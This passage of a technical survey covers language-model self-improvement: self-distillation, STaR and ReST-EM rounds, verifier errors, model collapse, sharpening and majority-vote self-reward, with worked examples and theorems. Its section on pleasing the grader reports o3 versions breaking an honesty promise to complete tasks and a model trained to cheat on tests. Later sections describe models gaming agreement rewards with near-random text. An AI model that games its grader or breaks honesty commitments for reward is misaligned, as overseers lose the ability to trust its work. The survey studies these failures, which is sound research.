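Updating the informed copy can make the problem worse. When it slowly took on the student's new weights, responses shortened faster and accuracy fell further than when it stayed frozen. Kim and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which the student's growing confidence makes the teacher more confident too. Hübotter and colleagues had found that slow updates did no harm on programming tasks, but they updated the copy more slowly and tested on familiar problems.

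Zhao and colleagues trained on reference solutions in mathematics and saw gains, so the damage is not inevitable there. One likely reason is that they capped how much any single token could contribute. Kim and colleagues found that the student and the informed copy diverged most at words of doubt, by up to 6.8 times the average at "Hmm", and a cap limits the effect of such tokens. But the two experiments also differed in response length, the divergence and much else, and neither isolates the reason.

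### Conversations in which the information arrives piece by piece

When both copies of the model have the same information in different forms, the student isn't held back by missing knowledge. *Found in Conversation*, by Chen and colleagues, applies self-distillation to this case. The student receives a word problem over several turns, and the teacher receives the same facts as a list in a single prompt. Any difference between their answers therefore comes from how the facts are presented.

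A warm-up stage teaches the model to wait or ask for missing facts instead of guessing. In the second stage, the student writes the replies to the early turns. Training then uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare the probabilities that the student and teacher copies assign to the final answer only. That answer comes from the teacher, so the training is on-policy for the earlier turns but not for the answer.

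For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy over several turns was 44.7% before training and 55.6% after the warm-up. Self-distillation raised it to 60.0% when the early replies came from a fixed collection and to 71.7% when the student wrote them itself. The latter is about the same as the original model's 71.5% when it was given all the facts at once. The gap of nearly 12 points between the two versions of self-distillation is direct evidence that distribution shift matters over turns. Self-distillation also worked better than learning from a larger teacher. It raised a 3B model's accuracy from 39.2% to 60.4%, whereas ordinary distillation from the 8B model lowered it to 30.7%.

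Training lowered the smallest model's score by 7.6 points when it received the facts as a list in a single prompt, while the four larger models changed little. The trained models also did much better at writing database queries and calling software tools over several turns, after brief fine-tuning on at most 201 examples per task. All the tests used a simulated user who cooperates and never changes the goal, and the mathematics test had about 100 problems. In a preliminary trial where the user stated false values and corrected them later, the trained Llama 3.1 8B did about as well as before.

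## When repeated training on verified outputs converges

Self-distillation works only if a copy of the model can make good use of feedback. An older and simpler loop needs nothing more than a verdict on each finished answer:

1. The current model writes one or more answers to each training question.
2. A verifier accepts some of them.
3. Supervised fine-tuning makes the accepted answers more likely.
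4. The resulting model begins the next round.

The idea goes back to expert iteration, which Anthony, Tian and Barber introduced in 2017. A fast policy plays against itself, a slower tree search uses that policy to find better moves, and the policy then learns to imitate the search. Because the search relies on the policy, it improves whenever the policy does. For language models, repeated sampling and a verifier usually replace the search.

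*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the loop to written reasoning. It prompted GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, with a few worked examples, had it write out its reasoning for each question, and trained it on the reasoning that led to correct answers. Each round restarted from the original weights to limit overfitting. The model scored 72.5% on CommonSenseQA, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model 30 times its size.

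This loop stalls once the model solves no new training questions, because failed questions add no training data. STaR therefore shows the model the right answer to a failed question, asks for reasoning that leads to it, and trains on that reasoning as if there had been no hint. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) reports that in early tests such hints produced many more solutions that reached the right answer through wrong reasoning. The paper's own version, ReST-EM, omits the hints. It samples 32 solutions to each mathematics problem, or 64 to each programming problem, and trains on at most 10 accepted solutions per problem.

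The loop is still in use. *AdaSTaR* (Koh, Oh and colleagues, 2025) reports that two reasoning models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5, both included a stage of it in their training. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) lists it among the methods for the repeated rounds of current post-training.

### The ideal update

Let r(x, y) be 1 if the verifier accepts answer y to question x, and 0 otherwise. With unlimited samples and an exact fit, one round produces the policy

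π_new(y | x) = π(y | x) r(x, y) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the probability that the old policy's answer is accepted. If a model solves a problem by one method 20% of the time, by another 10% of the time, and otherwise fails, the new probabilities are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. With a perfect verifier, accuracy on the training questions is therefore 100% after a single round, and further rounds change nothing. Real models take several rounds and still fall short, so a useful theory has to explain the departures from this formula.

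Singh and colleagues derive the update from expectation-maximization, a standard statistical method for fitting a model when part of the data is hidden. For any distribution q over accepted answers,

log Z(x) ≥ −KL(q ‖ π).

The expectation step sets q to π r / Z, which makes the two sides equal. The maximization step fine-tunes the model toward q, which raises the right-hand side. The average of log Z(x) over the training questions therefore cannot fall.

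In practice, a question with many accepted answers supplies more training data than a question with few, and the guarantee then applies to the plain acceptance rate J. Since u ≥ 1 + log u for any positive u,

J(π_new) ≥ J(π) + E[ r(x, y) log( π_new(y | x) / π(y | x) ) ], with y drawn from π.

The last term is zero if the model doesn't change, and fine-tuning maximizes it. Its gradient at the starting point is E[ r ∇ log π ], the policy gradient. So one small step on fresh samples is ordinary reinforcement learning, and many steps on the same samples make up a round of expectation-maximization. Zelikman and colleagues had already described STaR as an approximate policy gradient.

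The guarantee that the acceptance rate won't fall requires only that fine-tuning fit the accepted answers better than the current model does, given enough samples to represent everything the model might write. The formula for π_new, and therefore convergence in one round, requires an exact fit. Neither guarantee covers new questions. In Singh and colleagues' experiments with Google's PaLM 2 models, accuracy on the training problems rose steadily over the rounds. On new mathematics problems, most of the gain came in the first round, and on new programming problems, accuracy fell in the second. They suspect overfitting, since there were only 2,342 programming problems to train on.

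Repeating the loop still helped somewhat. The larger PaLM 2 model reached 41.9% on MATH after three rounds, compared with 40.3% after one round with three times as many solutions per problem.

### Rare answers and slow growth

If the model has a 0.001 probability of answering a question correctly, 16 samples contain a right answer only about 1.6% of the time, and a 50% chance of getting one takes 693 samples. With 16 samples per question, about 16 out of 1,000 such questions yield anything to train on. The model can improve on the rest only if what it learns from other questions carries over.

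Imperfect fitting slows the loop even when the model produces right answers. Suppose each round only doubles the odds of a right answer. A model that starts at 1% has odds of 1 to 99, so it reaches 56% after seven rounds and 91% after ten. A model that starts at 0.1% passes 50% after ten rounds, only three rounds later. A low starting point therefore adds few rounds as long as the odds keep doubling, but they can't double in a round that produces no right answer.

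### How much accepted data a round needs

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, analyze rounds with a limited number of samples. The model draws up to m answers to each question and keeps the first one accepted. Fine-tuning then picks the policy that best fits the accepted answers from a finite class Π. The class must contain the exactly filtered version of the current model, and every question must have some chance of success. If the verifier accepts exactly the right answers, accuracy after the round is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at least

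1 − (Z_avg / Z_min) √( 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n_acc ).

Here n_acc is the number of accepted answers, Z_avg is the average chance that a question yields one, and Z_min is the chance for the hardest question. The ratio appears because the training data includes few examples of hard questions, while all questions count equally in the test.

Suppose the model solves half of 4,000 questions 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and log(|Π|/δ) is 10. With one answer per question, the ratio is 5, about 2,000 answers are accepted, and the guarantee is 50%. With 16 answers per question, the ratio falls to 1.11, about 3,630 answers are accepted, and the guarantee rises to 92%.

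To follow several rounds, Liu and colleagues assume that nearly every question's chance of success is at least a fixed fraction c of the average. Apart from small corrections, a model with accuracy x then has an accuracy after the next round of at least

F(x) = 1 − k/√x, with k = √( 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n ) / c,

where n is the number of questions per round. A better model gets more answers accepted and so has more to learn from. With k = 0.2, a model that starts at 10% has a guarantee of 37% after one round, then 67%, then 76%, approaching 77%. At 4%, the guarantee for the next round is zero. The guarantee rises from round to round only for starting points between 4.4% and 77%, and four times as many questions would widen this range to between 1% and 89%.

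Liu and colleagues conclude that self-improvement works best on moderately difficult tasks and eventually levels off. The theorem gives only limited support for this because F is a lower bound. A model that starts at 90% is guaranteed at least 79% in the next round, but it may well improve. The experiments provide more direct evidence. The table shows accuracy before training and after three rounds, on GSM8K and on the easier problems in a DeepMind dataset.

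| Model | GSM8K, before / after | DeepMind problems, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.0 / 2.7 | 18.9 / 36.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.1 / 5.6 | 37.0 / 54.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.4 / 13.6 | 55.9 / 70.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.1 / 20.2 | 74.0 / 83.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 27.5 / 30.7 | 85.1 / 92.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 38.6 / 43.8 | 97.9 / 96.7 |

Models that initially scored between about 20% and 55% improved the most, and those that started below 10% or near 100% did not improve. The GSM8K scores are oddly low, given that GPT-3.5 scored 75.9% in 2023, so the setup probably left the models little room to reason. The results may not apply to models that write long chains of thought.

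### When a rising order of difficulty helps

A model that solves 60% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones gets 600 accepted answers from 1,000 easy questions, but 400 from 1,000 questions split evenly between easy and hard. Starting with the easy ones gives the first round more training data, and the improved model can then solve more of the hard ones.

Liu and colleagues' second theorem compares two schedules with the same number of questions per round. One spends a round on each of L difficulty levels, from easiest to hardest, and the other trains on an even mixture of the levels for L rounds. The theorem assumes that, for every model close to the starting one, accuracy on level i is between ((i + 1)/i)^β′ and ((i + 1)/i)^β times accuracy on level i + 1. If β′ and β are both 0.3, the model solves level 1 about 1.23 times as often as level 2. When the starting accuracy is within a certain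 range, the guarantees for both schedules rise from round to round. If the starting accuracy also exceeds a separate threshold, the easiest-to-hardest schedule ends with the better guarantee.

The second threshold depends on the gap between levels. If the gap is small, the order hardly matters. If it is very large, the model moves up to a level where it still gets few answers accepted. The advantage also disappears abruptly when each round has too few questions.

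The premises conflict when data are plentiful. If the model always solves level 1 at least 1.39 times as often as level 3 (β′ = 0.3 again), its accuracy on level 3 cannot exceed 72%. Yet under the first theorem, accuracy on any level approaches 100% as the number of questions grows, apart from a small share of exceptions. The second theorem is therefore more useful for identifying which factors matter than for its specific numbers.

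The theory's main predictions held in experiments. Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B to find the length of the shortest path through a network. Ordering the questions from easy to hard helped most at moderate gaps, and for models that started between 35% and 55%, the advantage appeared at roughly 2,000 to 3,000 questions per round. With Qwen3 8B on the DeepMind problems, a partial shift from easy to hard beat a complete one for nine of ten kinds of problem. On one kind, a mostly complete shift gained 17.1 points over the mixture, compared with 10.6 for a complete shift. On finding the nearest integer root, a mild shift gained 2.5 points and a complete shift lost 6.6. Many of the other differences were within the margin of error, and the comparison left out the kinds of problem on which the schedule had made almost no difference.

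Koh and colleagues found that in ten rounds of ordinary STaR on science questions, without any schedule, the model trained on some easy questions 10 to 13 times and on some hard ones only once or twice. Their method, AdaSTaR, gives priority to questions the model has not tried for a while, and among those the hardest, but it mixes in easier ones while the model is weak. It had the best accuracy on all six benchmarks and used 58.6% less computation on average than the most accurate alternative.

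### Whether the reasoning improves as well

An answer key checks only the final answer, so it can accept a solution in which two wrong steps cancel out. *RL-STaR* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives conditions under which such flawed reasoning disappears over repeated rounds of training. The paper assumes that every solution has N steps, each step has M possible results, and each question has exactly one correct chain of steps. It also assumes that the model sees only the previous step's result when it writes the next step, makes every possible error equally often, and after each round exactly matches the step frequencies in the accepted solutions.

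Let p be the probability that each step is right in a two-step solution with two possible results per step. The final answer is right if both steps are right, which has probability p², or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)². Each round of training therefore squares the odds of a right step. With p = 0.6, the odds go from 1.5 to 2.25 to 5.06, and the share of right final answers rises from 52% to 57%, 72%, 93% and then 99.7%, while the flawed solutions disappear.

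The main theorem extends this to any N and M. If the model is better than chance at every step, all steps improve toward perfect accuracy. If it is at chance on exactly one step, the first round lifts that step above chance, and all steps then improve as in the first case. If it is at chance on two or more steps, nothing changes, because the accepted solutions contain no information about which steps were right.

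This result depends heavily on the assumption that the model sees only the previous step. An ordinary language model sees the question and all its earlier steps, so it can learn to follow a particular error with the error that cancels it. In the example above, the verifier accepts 52% of all solutions, including 16% that are flawed, so 31% of the accepted solutions are flawed. Under the ideal update for whole responses, such a model answers every question correctly after one round, but 31% of its solutions remain flawed indefinitely because the verifier accepts the flawed solutions too.

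Chang and colleagues tested the theory by training small models to convert numbers to binary and interleave two strings, in a setup where most of the premises held. Accuracy roughly followed the predicted curves but rose faster, because the models did not fit the data exactly. They gave extra probability to whatever was most common in it, which in these tasks was the correct step. For the same reason, accuracy rose even with two steps at chance, where the theory predicts no change, though it stayed well short of perfect.

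In practice, flawed reasoning can also become more common. Koh and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the reasoning behind accepted answers. When training favored hard questions without regard to the model's strength, flawed reasoning was 9% more common on average. The problem is worse on yes-or-no questions, where a model can guess the right answer half the time even if its reasoning is worthless.

### When the verifier makes mistakes

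A verifier can also be wrong about the answer itself. Suppose 50% of a model's answers are correct, and the verifier accepts each of them 80% of the time. Another 5% are one particular wrong answer that the verifier always accepts, and the remaining 45% are wrong answers that it always rejects. Under exact updates, the first round keeps 45% of the original answers, of which 40 percentage points are correct, so accuracy rises to 0.40/0.45 ≈ 89%. But accuracy falls in each further round, because the verifier still accepts only 80% of the correct answers and all of the wrong ones that remain.

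| Rounds | Accuracy | Share of answers the verifier accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45% |
| 1 | 89% | 82% |
| 5 | 77% | 85% |
| 10 | 52% | 90% |
| 11 | 46% | 91% |
| 20 | 10% | 98% |

The acceptance rate rises in every round, as expectation-maximization guarantees, while accuracy falls from 89% to 10%. Anyone who monitors only the acceptance rate will miss this decline.

In general, if the verifier accepts answer y with probability a(x, y), then after t rounds

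π_t(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) × a(x, y)^t.

Repeated training eventually moves all the probability to the answers that the verifier accepts most often, however rare they were at first. Rejecting some correct answers does no lasting harm if the verifier accepts every wrong answer even less often. Accuracy declines when the verifier accepts some wrong answer more often than the correct ones.

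The outcome also depends on whether the verifier's errors vary or are consistent. In the example, its verdict on a correct answer varies from one check to the next, as it might with a language model as judge. A test suite usually gives the same verdict each time. If it always rejected a fifth of the correct answers (those in an unusual format, say) and always accepted the rest, accuracy would rise to 89% and stay there. When verdicts vary, taking the majority of three independent ones raises the acceptance of correct answers to about 90% and delays the fall in accuracy below 50% to the twenty-first round, but accuracy still converges to the same limit.

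Stopping after the first round keeps the 89%, but knowing when to stop requires some questions with trustworthy answers. Another option is to mix trusted correct answers into the training data. If they make up a share λ of the data in every round, accuracy in the example settles at λ/0.2 when λ is below 0.2. A 10% share holds accuracy at 50%, and a share above 20% raises it toward 100%. Trusted data can therefore outweigh a flaw in the verifier, but only if there is enough to replace the correct answers lost to that flaw in each round. Restarting from the original weights, as STaR and ReST-EM do, does not protect against the flaw under exact updates, because the training data still come from the latest model.

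### Model collapse

Model collapse is the loss of quality or variety in a model trained repeatedly on generated data. It does not occur if the model exactly fits unlimited, unfiltered samples of its own output, because the model then stays the same. With limited samples, rare answers drop out by chance. An answer with a probability of 1% is missing from 100 samples 37% of the time. When it is missing, a model that fits the samples exactly will never give it again.

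Even a perfect verifier can't fully prevent the loss of variety, because it accepts every correct answer equally. Suppose a model solves a problem by two correct methods equally often, and in each round it learns to match the proportions found in 10 accepted solutions. The chance that two of its solutions use different methods then shrinks on average by a tenth per round, from 50% to 24% after seven rounds.

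A few rounds of ReST-EM seem to have avoided serious harm of this kind. Singh and colleagues drew up to K solutions per problem and checked whether any was right. The trained model beat the original at every K, although its lead was usually largest at K = 1. Training can damage a model's confidence estimates sooner than its accuracy. *EpiCaR* (2026) describes STaR as putting accuracy first and often making a model's confidence a worse guide to whether it is right.

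Liu and colleagues' first theorem gives a condition under which verification prevents a collapse in quality. If the starting accuracy is in the range where the guaranteed accuracy rises (4.4% to 77% in the example), accuracy will, with high probability, stay above its starting level after every round. The theorem requires a reliable verifier and enough accepted answers in each round.

Their experiments indicate that filtering out errors does not help a model that has too few correct answers left to learn from. On the hardest versions of the shortest-path task, some models' accuracy fell to zero for at least one path length, even though the training kept only correct answers. On GSM8K, Qwen3 8B's score fell from 27.5% to 21.6% after one round with 600 questions and had recovered only to 23.5% after three. With 2,400 questions, it rose to 30.7%, or to 32.9% with 16 answers to each question.

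### Learning to please the grader

The rule for verifier errors applies to general strategies as well as to single answers. When what the grader accepts differs from what the task requires, a model that works out what the grader will accept can earn slightly more reward than a model that does the task. In most training both models earn the same reward, so their behavior looks the same.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. If a model acts differently after reading about a different grader, its behavior depends on what it has learned about the grader.

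They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model could complete a programming task only by breaking a promise to be honest. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards completion, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to follow the grader's preferred programming style also grew during the run, while choices between other parties changed much less.

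The growth was uneven across evaluations, and safety training might have reduced it. The run also used reinforcement learning rather than rounds of filtering and fine-tuning, but both methods reinforce whatever the grader accepts. Højmark and colleagues separately compared the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to cheat on tests. The original shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the version trained to cheat shifted by 86.

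Variety in the training tasks may encourage reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still take over if the tasks are diverse enough. As an invented example, suppose each task has its own good habit with a starting weight of 1%, reward-seeking starts at 0.01%, and every successful round of training doubles the weight of whatever the model used. With one task, both double together and the habit stays 100 times as common. With ten tasks and twenty rounds split equally among them, each habit doubles only twice, but reward-seeking can double in all twenty rounds, which multiplies its weight by about a million.

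Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, in order to test arguments about them that have so far been mostly qualitative. The effect of varied training problems would be a useful test case, because variety is also a common remedy for overfitting. If the toy model is right, adding variety could help a model solve new problems and also make it more inclined to please its grader.

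## Convergence without outside feedback

A verifier with an answer key or a test suite brings new information into every round of training because its verdicts depend on facts outside the model. A model that grades its own answers gets no such information. By the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, no processing can add information about the right answers to what the model and the questions already contain. Yet models trained on their own judgments have often done better on tests. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains these gains in terms of computation. A model may have the knowledge for a good answer but rarely write it, and training can make that knowledge usable without adding to it.

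### Easy to score, hard to find

Suppose a model starts its response with token A 60% of the time and with token B 40% of the time. After A, it continues in one of three equally likely ways, so each complete response has a probability of 0.2. After B, it continues in one particular way 90% of the time, so that response has a probability of 0.36. This is the most probable response, but a model that always writes its most probable next token starts with A and never produces it.

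Scoring a given response only requires multiplying its token probabilities, but finding the most probable response may require searching through a very large number of them. Huang and colleagues prove that this search is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method solves every instance efficiently, although real prompts may be easier.

Sharpening means moving a model's probability onto the responses it already scores highest. The score is called a self-reward, and in most of the theory it is log π(y | x), the log-probability of the whole response. Let y*(x) be the most probable response to prompt x under the original model π. A new model π̂ is (ε, δ)-sharpened if, on all but a share ε of prompts,

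π̂(y*(x) | x) ≥ 1 − δ.

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.4, the new model gives the original model's top response a probability of at least 0.6 on 95% of prompts. Any δ below 1/2 is enough for many purposes. If a response has more than half of the probability, each of its tokens has more than half of the probability at its position, so always choosing the most probable token produces that response.

In the example, squaring the probabilities of the complete responses and rescaling them to sum to 1 raises the top response from 36% to 52%, and choosing the most probable token at each step then produces that response. Squaring the token probabilities one position at a time would instead raise A from 60% to 69%. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) proves that the difference between the two procedures depends on how spread out the continuations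 after each token are, so no method that uses only the next-token probabilities can reproduce the sharpening of whole responses.

### How many samples sharpening needs

A method that learns by sampling can only find y*(x) if the model sometimes writes it. Huang and colleagues measure this with the coverage coefficient,

C = average over prompts of 1 / π(y*(x) | x).

A top response with a probability of 0.36 contributes 2.8 to the average, and one with a probability of 0.001 contributes 1,000, so a few difficult prompts can dominate. Length matters a great deal because the token probabilities multiply. A top response of 500 tokens contributes about 150 if each token has a probability of 0.99, and about 10²³ if each has a probability of 0.9.

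The theory counts samples. A learner may draw N responses to each of n prompts and read off their probabilities, but it may not inspect the weights. For some classes Π of models, every such learner needs at least on the order of

C log|Π| / ε²

samples, up to logarithmic factors, to give the top response more than half of the probability on all but a share ε of prompts. Training on best-of-N nearly achieves this. It keeps the most probable of the N responses to each prompt, fine-tunes on those, and needs on the order of

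C log|Π| log(1/δ) / (δε²)

samples. For a fixed δ, the two expressions match up to logarithmic factors.

An example with C = 50 and ε = 0.1 shows where C/ε comes from. If 1/π(y*) averages 50, it can exceed 500 on at most a tenth of the prompts. On the rest, the model writes its top response with probability at least 1/500, so 810 draws include it at least 80% of the time. The other factor, log|Π|/(δε), is the number of prompts that fine-tuning needs to generalize. Drawing more responses only for the prompts that need them improves the dependence on accuracy from 1/ε² to 1/ε.

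The guarantee for best-of-N assumes that some model in the class reproduces the best-of-N policy exactly. This assumption can fail, because the fine-tuned model has to write in one attempt what previously took choosing among many. The guarantee is also useful only if C is moderate. As evidence that it is, Huang and colleagues show that most of their models wrote at least one correct response in 50 attempts on most prompts. However, C depends on the single most probable response, and any particular wording of a long solution may be extremely rare. A relaxed version of the theory, which also accepts responses nearly as probable as the best, needs much less coverage.

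Reinforcement learning can sharpen too. With the self-reward and a KL penalty of weight β for moving away from the original model, the exact solution is

π_new(y | x) proportional to π(y | x)^(1 + 1/β).

With β = 1 this squares the probabilities, and a smaller β raises them to a higher power. The guarantee also assumes a margin between the best response and the next best. If their probabilities are 0.30 and 0.29, their rewards differ by only 0.03, and training barely favors the better one. Best-of-N picks the better one whenever it has drawn both.

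In return, reinforcement learning can explore. One version adds a bonus for trying responses the learner knows little about. The number of samples it needs depends on how much the scores of some responses reveal about the scores of others, not on C. Suppose each log-probability is a weighted sum of d known features of the response, plus a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Enough observed scores then determine the weights, and so the scores of responses the model has never written. The number of samples needed then grows polynomially with d, while best-of-N can need exponentially many. But neural networks don't come with a list of known features, and the result covers only the number of samples, not the computation needed to decide what to try next.

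### Sharpening real models

Huang and colleagues tested the premise that probable responses are good ones. They used seven models, including GPT-3.5 and several small open-weight models, and six sets of mathematics, logic and science questions. Choosing the most probable of 50 responses did better than taking a single random response for every model and task. It also did better than always writing the most probable token for at least one model on every task, but not for all models. Most of the gain came from the first 10 to 20 responses.

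In some cases more samples made the results worse. Llama 3.2 3B was sometimes too weak for its probabilities to be a useful guide. GPT-3.5 lost accuracy on grade-school problems because selecting by probability favored short responses with little reasoning.

Fine-tuning on the selected responses preserved some of the benefit. Compared with always choosing the most probable token, it raised Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy by 19% on MATH, 12% on logic puzzles and 2% on grade-school problems, and Mistral 7B's by 9% on MATH. These are relative gains, so 19% would raise an accuracy of 40% to about 48%. They are also somewhat optimistic, because the experiment covered only promising combinations of model and task, and the results come from the best version saved during each training run.

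*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) later introduced a way to sample approximately from the power distribution π^α without training. Tomihari and Sato used it with α = 4 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 50.8% to 71.4%. Applying the same power to one token at a time takes less compute and gave 68.3%, most of the gain, despite the method's theoretical shortcomings. After fine-tuning on samples from π^α for 500 other problems, the model scored 64.3% with ordinary sampling and 72.2% with the token-by-token method.

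*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) trains a model on candidates it generates itself, weighted by a frozen copy's power distribution. Training used no reference answers, yet the model scored 3.8 points higher on MATH and 5.4 points higher on AIME problems than one trained from the same starting point, with the same budget, using GRPO on verified rewards. Applying the method after GRPO added up to 9.3 points. Much of what a model gains from verified rewards on benchmarks like these may therefore also be sharpening.

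### What repeated rounds guarantee

In the methods described so far, the original model supplies all the scores. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes training in which each new model supplies the scores for the next round. In every round, the current model writes two responses to each of n prompts, and training uses the difference between their log-probabilities under that model as the reward.

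For a single round, they prove a limit much like Huang and colleagues' lower bound. Let C₀ be the coverage coefficient of the starting model. On some problems, every method produces a new model that gives its own top response a probability of at most 1/2 on a share of prompts at least on the order of √(C₀ log|Π| / n). If C₀ is as large as n, one round can't be relied on.

Their main theorem covers T rounds. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own top response a probability of at most 1 − δ is no more than

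1/(γδ√n) × [ 1/√c + √C₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ].

The minimum confidence c is the lowest probability that any model in the sequence assigns to its top response on any prompt. The margin γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a top response and the next most likely response, across all prompts and rounds. For n = 10,000, c = 0.01, γ = δ = 0.5 and C₀ = 50, the bound without its constants and logarithms is 68% after one round, 49% after two and 43% after three, and it approaches 40% with more rounds. With four times as many prompts, it would approach 20%.

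The term with C₀ shrinks exponentially as rounds are added, but it is never larger than the permanent term. Since c also covers the starting model, 1/π(y*) is at most 1/c on every prompt, and so C₀ is at most 1/c. Any number of further rounds can therefore at best halve the bound. A poor starting model also has a small c, which keeps the permanent term large. The theorem thus gives little support for Fu and colleagues' conclusion that repetition overcomes a poor starting model.

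The assumptions about c and γ are also hard to check, because they concern models that training has not yet produced. The theorem also requires β to be at most on the order of 1/√n. (Fu and colleagues write the penalty's weight as 1/β in one formula, but their training loss uses β in the same sense as here.) With n = 10,000, β is about 0.01, and an exact update raises the probabilities to roughly the 101st power. One exact round would then do nearly all the sharpening, and further rounds would mainly correct estimation errors.

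The larger limitation is that the theorem's guarantee concerns the final model's own top response, which need not be correct or even be the starting model's top response. For example, a model that answers every prompt with the same sentence with probability 1 satisfies the guarantee.

### Certainty about a wrong answer

Suppose a question has three possible answers, and the model assigns probability 0.35 to the right one and 0.40 and 0.25 to the two wrong ones. Each round uses the model's current log-probabilities as the reward with β = 1, so an exact update squares the probabilities and rescales them so that they sum to 1.

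| Round | Wrong answer | Right answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The process quickly makes the model certain of its initial top answer, even when that answer is wrong. If that answer is right on 70% of questions, exact updates end at an accuracy of 70%.

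The right answer gains slightly in the first round because it takes probability from the least likely answer. Tomihari and Sato show that, in general, accuracy changes with the power α at a rate equal to the covariance between correctness and log-probability. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a closely related measure, the average log-probability of right responses minus that of wrong ones. In the example, the right answer starts with a log-probability of −1.05 and the wrong ones average −1.10, so accuracy rises even though the top answer is wrong. After one squaring the gap is about zero, and then it turns negative, so an early improvement is no evidence that the limit is good.

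Tomihari and Sato also sharpened a network with random weights as a control. Its self-reward went up and its accuracy stayed at zero.

The choice of self-reward can also determine the outcome. Suppose a model reaches the right answer by ten different derivations, each with a probability of 6%, and writes one particular wrong response 10% of the time. All its other responses are wrong and rarer. A majority vote on final answers would pick the right answer, which has a total probability of 60%. But repeatedly squaring the probabilities of whole responses makes the wrong response more likely than all ten derivations combined by the third round.

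### Rewarding agreement

Training on the majority vote uses the most frequent final answer as the label and gives every matching response a reward of 1. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show that an exact update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, the wrong answer in the table would rise from 40% to 64% in one round, and the correct answer would fall from 35% to 21%. If the majority answer never changes, its probability approaches 1. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a similar result and notes that it holds whether or not the answer is correct.

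This theory treats each question separately. It predicts that accuracy will approach that of the starting model's majority vote, which is usually better than a single answer, and then stay there.

At first, experiments look much like this. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the most common of its 32 answers to each question. The model's accuracy on three sets of competition problems peaked at about double its level before training. With two of the three training sets, this peak matched that of a model trained on the true answers.

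With the third set, DAPO, which contains 17,398 harder problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while accuracy from training on the true answers kept improving. The reward for agreement jumped at the time of the collapse. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every question, which earns the full reward because the answers always agree. Accuracy also collapsed on the easier MATH problems after more than two passes through the data.

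He et al. looked for settings that would prevent the collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on DAPO with five self-rewards, tuning each separately. Nearly every setting led to a rise, then a fall, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the probability of the whole response produced very short answers. Rewarding low entropy, meaning little uncertainty about each next token, produced repetitive text, since repeated phrases are easy to predict. Majority voting and self-certainty, which rewards next-token probabilities that are far from uniform, declined more slowly.

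Self-certainty did worse in a broader comparison. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that it led to collapse in every setting they tried. Majority voting produced lasting gains only for models with extra mathematical pretraining. For Qwen2.5-3B on science questions, the gains disappeared after about 500 steps.

He and colleagues also trained separate copies of the model on 25 single problems, rewarding low entropy. For 22 of them, training only made the model more certain of the answer it already favored, right or wrong. In another experiment, they chose 32 problems on which the majority answer was nearly always wrong. After 100 steps, all the majority answers were wrong, yet the model improved on two other sets of competition problems. These labels can't have taught it the right answers, so some of the early gains under self-reward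 probably come from something simpler, such as learning to present a final answer in the expected format.

### Why more problems can make it worse

He et al. trained a model for 600 steps on random subsets of DAPO. The model remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more, even though adding training data usually makes a model more reliable. The theory that treats each question separately can't explain this collapse, or why a model would end up giving the same answer to every question.

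Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposes an explanation based on weights that affect all questions at once. In Ding's model there are N questions with two possible answers, "yes" and "no". The log-odds of "yes" on question i are

z_i = u_i + λv,

where u_i affects only that question, v affects all of them, and λ is the strength of the shared influence. Training adjusts u_i only when question i comes up, but it adjusts v at every step.

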